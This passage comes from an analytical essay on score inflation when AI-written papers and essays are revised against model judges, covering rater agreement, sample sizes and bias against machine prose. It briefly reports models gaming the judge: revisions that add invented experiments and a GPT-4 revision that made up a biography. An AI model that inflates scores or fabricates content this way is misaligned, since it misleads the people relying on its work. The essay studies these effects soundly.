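Even when revision does raise a paper's score, the rise may be deserved, because a reader who understands the paper better may rightly rate it higher. *HLER* (2026), which describes a system that writes economics papers, reports a pattern that fits this explanation. Over two or three revisions of 12 papers, the AI reviewer's overall score rose from 4.8 to 6.3. Its marks rose by 2.1 points for clarity but only 0.3 for novelty, which revision could do little to change.

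The rhetoric study, however, suggests that AI reviewers weren't simply rewarding clearer writing. When a reviewer changed its overall score, its marks for contribution and soundness usually changed too, while its marks for presentation were only weakly related. This isn't conclusive, because clearer writing can make a contribution easier to recognise.

None of the three main studies collected human ratings of the revised papers, which would be the obvious way to find out whether they had improved. Hatzel and colleagues had only AI scores for the edited versions, and Li, Wang and colleagues had human scores only for the originals. In *LLM-REVal*, two co-authors checked whether revisions had addressed specific criticisms of the 22 model-written papers. They examined 117 criticisms that the second review had not repeated and agreed that 81 had led to improvements. Another 77 came up again even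 though editing could have fixed them. The success rate over all 194 is therefore 42%, not the 46.55% that the paper gives by dividing by 174. The check shows that many revisions addressed real complaints, but the co-authors did not look for new faults or rate the papers as a whole.

These three studies show how much AI reviewers' scores change when papers are revised, but without an independent measure of quality, nobody can calculate how much of that change is inflation. A rise of half a point could be wholly deserved or wholly inflated. The exception is any rise that came from adding invented experiments, which is inflation because they could not have improved the research.

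*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did have people compare revised papers with the originals. Its loop revised the presentation of machine learning papers to raise their scores on a rubric designed to predict citations, working each time from the best-scoring version so far. For each of 364 papers, three people with PhDs or PhD study in a relevant field compared the two versions without knowing which was the revision. A majority preferred the revision for 79% of the papers, and revisions won 74% of the individual votes. Revising against a model judge can therefore improve papers in the judgment of expert readers, and some of the gains in the other studies are probably deserved.

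However, preferences don't show how much a paper improved. With OpenAI's o3 model, the judge's average score for borderline papers rose by 3.33 points when the author model saw the rubric, and by 1.24 when it was only told to increase a paper's impact. Seeing the rubric therefore added about two points, but readers never compared the two kinds of revision, so it is unclear whether those points reflected better papers.

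In a smaller experiment in *ARISE* (2025), people and the judge used the same rubric, which is necessary for calculating inflation. Four experts scored five model-written survey papers before and after revision, and the average score rose from 70.2 to 83.7 out of 100. All four saw an improvement. However, the papers started as a system's own first drafts, so they probably had more obvious faults than papers researchers had already prepared for a conference.

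## How far human ratings can settle the question

In the college essay experiment, the judge's scores rose while human ratings stayed roughly level and then fell. Level ratings could mean that the essays hadn't improved, or that the raters didn't notice the improvement. Raters often disagree, may tire or give nearly every text a similar mark, and may mark prose down because it sounds machine-written.

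### How well readers agree

Even specialists often disagree. In the papers that Hatzel and colleagues collected, different reviewers' overall scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.264. The correlation was 0.210 for accepted papers and 0.408 for rejected ones, although only 26 rejected papers had more than one review. Part of the disagreement arises because reviewers use the scale differently. Hatzel and colleagues cite an earlier study of conference reviews that found a correlation of 0.55 after adjusting for this.

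Agreement between human raters on creative work varies widely. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), pairs of computer science PhD students scored 50 outputs from each of three creative tasks, using the same rubric as a model judge. Their scores correlated at 0.78 for poetry, 0.73 for short stories and 0.70 for inventive solutions to practical problems. The three raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) also shared a rubric, but their scores correlated at an average of 0.280 for outreach messages and 0.226 for invented acronyms.

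Averaging several ratings helps. If two individual raters correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of k raters should correlate at

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.264 between individual raters and three raters per panel, the reliability of a panel's average, R, is 0.52. A judge's scores should correlate with that average at no more than √R, even if the judge perfectly measures what the raters have in common. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* treats the agreement between individual raters as the practical ceiling for a judge, but this is too low when the judge is compared with a panel's average. For the acronyms, √R is 0.68, three times the agreement of 0.226 between individual raters.

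The same formula gives a rough lower limit on how well individual raters agree about application essays. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five admissions officers rate up to 100 essays each for a master's programme in public policy. The officers' average ratings correlated at 0.70 with a score based on a language model's marks, which is possible only if individual officers' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.17 or more. The true figure could be much higher, though the limit is slightly too high because Isley and colleagues fitted the model-based score to the same officers' ratings.

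### What a study of 23 essays could miss

Suppose readers score 23 essays, the number Pan and colleagues used, before and after revision. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the figure assumed earlier for the gap between judge and human scores, the standard error of the mean change is again about 0.31 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.65 points on either side of the mean.

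If the average human score doesn't change, the essays could still have improved or worsened by up to 0.6 points. A true improvement would have to be about 0.9 points to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, and many worthwhile revisions probably achieve less than that. But if the judge's score rose by three points while the human average stayed level, the study would still be good evidence of more than two points of inflation.

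The late fall in the GPT-3.5 essays' human scores needs the same caution. Within a single history setting, a fall of less than about 0.65 points could be chance. Combining all four settings gives 92 runs, which would lower that threshold to about 0.31 points if the runs were independent. But they all started from the same 23 essays, so the real threshold is probably between the two.

Agreement among raters affects the 1.5 points directly. If different people score the two versions, the variance of the differences is

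s² = v + 2(1 − r)σ²/k,

where v is the variance in how much the essays really changed, σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings, and k is the number of raters per version. Take σ = 2 points and v = 0.25. With three raters who correlate at 0.264, like the paper reviewers, s is about 1.5 and the interval is 0.64 points either way. If the raters correlate at 0.78, like the students with the poetry rubric, the interval shrinks to 0.40. Ten raters per version would do about as well even with the lower agreement.

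These calculations treat the essays' scores as independent, but the same people usually score many essays. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models using safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations. In one comparison, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when they accounted for the same raters having scored every conversation. They recommend using more raters per item.

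Asking readers which version they prefer avoids the problem of different scales, but it still takes many judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference as roughly

n = 2.63/(p − 0.5)²,

where p is the share of judgments that favour the better version, leaving out ties. If readers prefer the revision 56% of the time, a study needs about 731 judgments. Three readers for each of 23 pairs would give 69, enough to detect a preference of about 70%, and the real requirement would be stricter because readers of the same pair don't give independent evidence.

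*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed human evaluations of longer model-written texts in 284 papers and found that power analysis, which estimates beforehand the sample size a study needs, was very rare. Only about half the papers gave guidelines for the raters or justified the choice of qualities to be rated. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model judge can replace human raters, recommends at least 100 items.

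### Tired raters and narrow scales

Pan and colleagues' 23 raters scored more than 900 essays three times each, or about 120 essays per person, so fatigue is a reasonable worry. Fatigue would add noise and could flatten the differences between rounds, but it wouldn't make later revisions score lower, because the essays came in random order and tired raters would have been no more likely to read a fifth revision than a first.

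Human raters who use only a narrow part of the scale can also make inflation look larger than it is. If a rater's marks rise by only half a point for every point of real quality, a two-point improvement will look like one point, and subtracting the rise in human ratings from the rise in the judge's scores will overstate inflation by one point. However, narrow use of the scale can't make an improvement look like a decline.

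The grammar and punctuation scores are some evidence that neither problem was severe. The same raters, using the same ten-point scale, gave the GPT-3.5 essays increasingly high marks for conventions as the rounds went on, so they could evidently detect an obvious improvement. Depth of reflection is harder to judge, so they may still have missed smaller gains there.

### Prose that sounds machine-written

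Isley and colleagues tested whether readers penalise essays they suspect of being machine-written. A commercial detector classified half of the 100 essays as probably AI-written. The officers rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written, on six-point scales. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would have been more suspicious of the AI-written one about 70% of the time. After adjustment for a model's assessment of quality, the officers' quality ratings were about 0.12 points lower for each one-point increase in suspicion. Whether the essay was actually AI-written made no clear difference to the rating.

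This doesn't prove that suspicion lowered the ratings. An officer may have suspected an essay because it was vague, a fault the model's assessment could have missed. But even if prejudice caused the whole drop, the effect would be fairly small. If revision made every college essay look two steps more suspicious, the penalty would be about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. It could be larger for essays that readers are nearly certain are AI-written, since the officers' ratings dropped markedly in that category.

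The timing of score changes in the college essay experiment also counts against a large penalty for machine-written prose. Human scores for the separate qualities generally improved after the first revision and levelled off or fell later. The first revision replaced a student's prose with a model's, so a large penalty should have lowered the scores at that point.

Readers who dislike AI writing may still prefer it when they aren't told which text is AI-edited. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 language technology researchers to compare 200 passages from papers with the versions GPT-3.5 produced when told to improve them. Two researchers judged each pair without being told which version was which. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no preference, they favoured the edited versions by 0.44 points for clarity and 0.25 for excitement. The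 preference was small for authenticity (0.12) and not statistically significant for trustworthiness (0.08). Yet the five researchers interviewed afterwards generally expressed negative attitudes towards AI writing. Miletić and Falk chose the pairs from those that differed most, so typical edits may have less effect.

Telling readers that AI was involved in a text can make them more likely to prefer it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 55% of the readers who knew how each abstract had been produced chose the model-edited one over the human-written and fully model-written ones. Readers who had to guess showed no significant preference. Keeping raters blind removes the effect of labels, but not the effect of their own guesses about how a text was produced.

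A dislike of machine-sounding prose can also be a fair judgment of the writing. A reader who marks down a revised essay because it is full of clichés is measuring quality.

### Which readers to ask

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared expert and general readers. Graduates of creative writing programmes and three models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 readers with the same kind of training as the graduates and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and model passages without knowing which was which.

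| | Experts chose the model's passage | General readers chose the model's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Model given instructions and examples | About 27% | About 57% |
| Model also trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The table shows choices for writing quality, and its first row is calculated from the published odds ratios. With ordinary prompting, experts and general readers reached opposite verdicts. Experts also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for general readers (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A study that used only general readers would have needed a very large sample and would then have found that the models wrote better.

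The experts' preference reversed when the models were trained on an author's books, so the experts must have been reacting to something in the prompted prose and not to AI authorship as such. A detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of those from the specially trained models. Clichés and other measurable features of style explained only about 16% of the penalty for detectable AI writing, and the rest is unexplained.

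*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds the same division in earlier studies. Average readers rated AI writing above human writing in two of them, while literary experts preferred professional writers in two others. Experience seems to matter for academic writing too. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who didn't know the source of an abstract thought AI-written ones were closer to ready for submission, and less experienced authors tended to mistake fluency for quality.

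The college essay raters have a background in the humanities, so they probably fall between general readers, who might have liked the later revisions more, and professional writers, who might have liked them less. No choice of reader is neutral, so a study should use the people the text is for. For a college application, those are admissions officers, and any distaste they have for AI prose should count in the ratings.

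Model judges tend to prefer the same writing as the general readers, or to prefer it more strongly. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* tested them on 4,729 human preferences from five collections, most of them experts' choices. GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 41% of the time on average, worse than guessing, and OpenAI's newer o3 agreed 64% of the time. The judge trained on professional edits agreed 74% of the time. Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each text from 1 (best) to 3. The first draft had an average rank of 2.26, and the edit this judge scored highest out of 20 averaged 1.58. An edit picked at random from those it scored at least as high as the draft averaged 2.09, so the writers saw little improvement when an edit only had to match or beat the draft's score.

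Newer judges also tend to prefer model-written text. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, against 2,490 for GPT-5.2's. (Elo ratings are calculated from head-to-head results.) The judge agreed moderately well with experts on which papers a review should cover, with a correlation of 0.552, but had trouble assessing the analysis. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both preferred model-written sections of research papers to the published originals. That study assumes that the published version is better, which won't always be true.

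When people disagree among themselves, a judge's disagreement with them is harder to interpret. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 qualities. The highest rank correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, and the correlation for surprise was 0.01. The judge may be insensitive to surprise, or the readers may have disagreed about which stories were surprising.

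### Measures that don't depend on taste

Answer keys, checking programs and reference texts avoid the disagreements between readers, but each covers only part of what makes a text good.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the final answer is right | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and the quality of the explanation |
| Checking program | Whether the output follows a rule, such as containing a word or passing a test | Any fault that nobody wrote a rule for |
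| Similarity to a reference | How far the output departs from one good version | Whether the departure is a fault or an equally good alternative |
| Blind human ratings | The effect on a reader, including qualities that are hard to define | Small changes, and errors the reader has no means of checking |

Similarity is the easiest of these to misread. The metric in Xu and colleagues' translation work and the table score in Kim's both penalise an acceptable alternative if it differs from the reference. A similarity score can also stay high when a revision reverses the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues asked a model to correct only the grammar of a student's essay on self-driving cars. The student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and the model changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The change made the essay's reasoning contradict its conclusion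 that America isn't ready for such cars, but it would barely lower a score based on shared words.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured large shifts in meaning even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. Such shifts are useful evidence that a revision changed more than it should have, but they can't show whether the essay improved, because a thorough rewrite of a bad essay would also change its meaning substantially.

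The clearest measures exist for mathematics, code and tables because people can specify a correct result before the model starts work. An answer key needs a single right answer, and a checking program needs a rule to apply. A reference works best when good outputs resemble one another, but two excellent personal essays may share neither facts nor structure. Experiments with the clearest measures therefore provide the least evidence about tasks where the judge has the most discretion. Inflation in essays could be larger or smaller than in those experiments.

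Readers can still check some parts of an essay. One group could rate single versions blind, as Pan and colleagues' raters did, while another compared each revision with the student's original and listed any invented facts. The second group would have caught the biography that GPT-4 made up.
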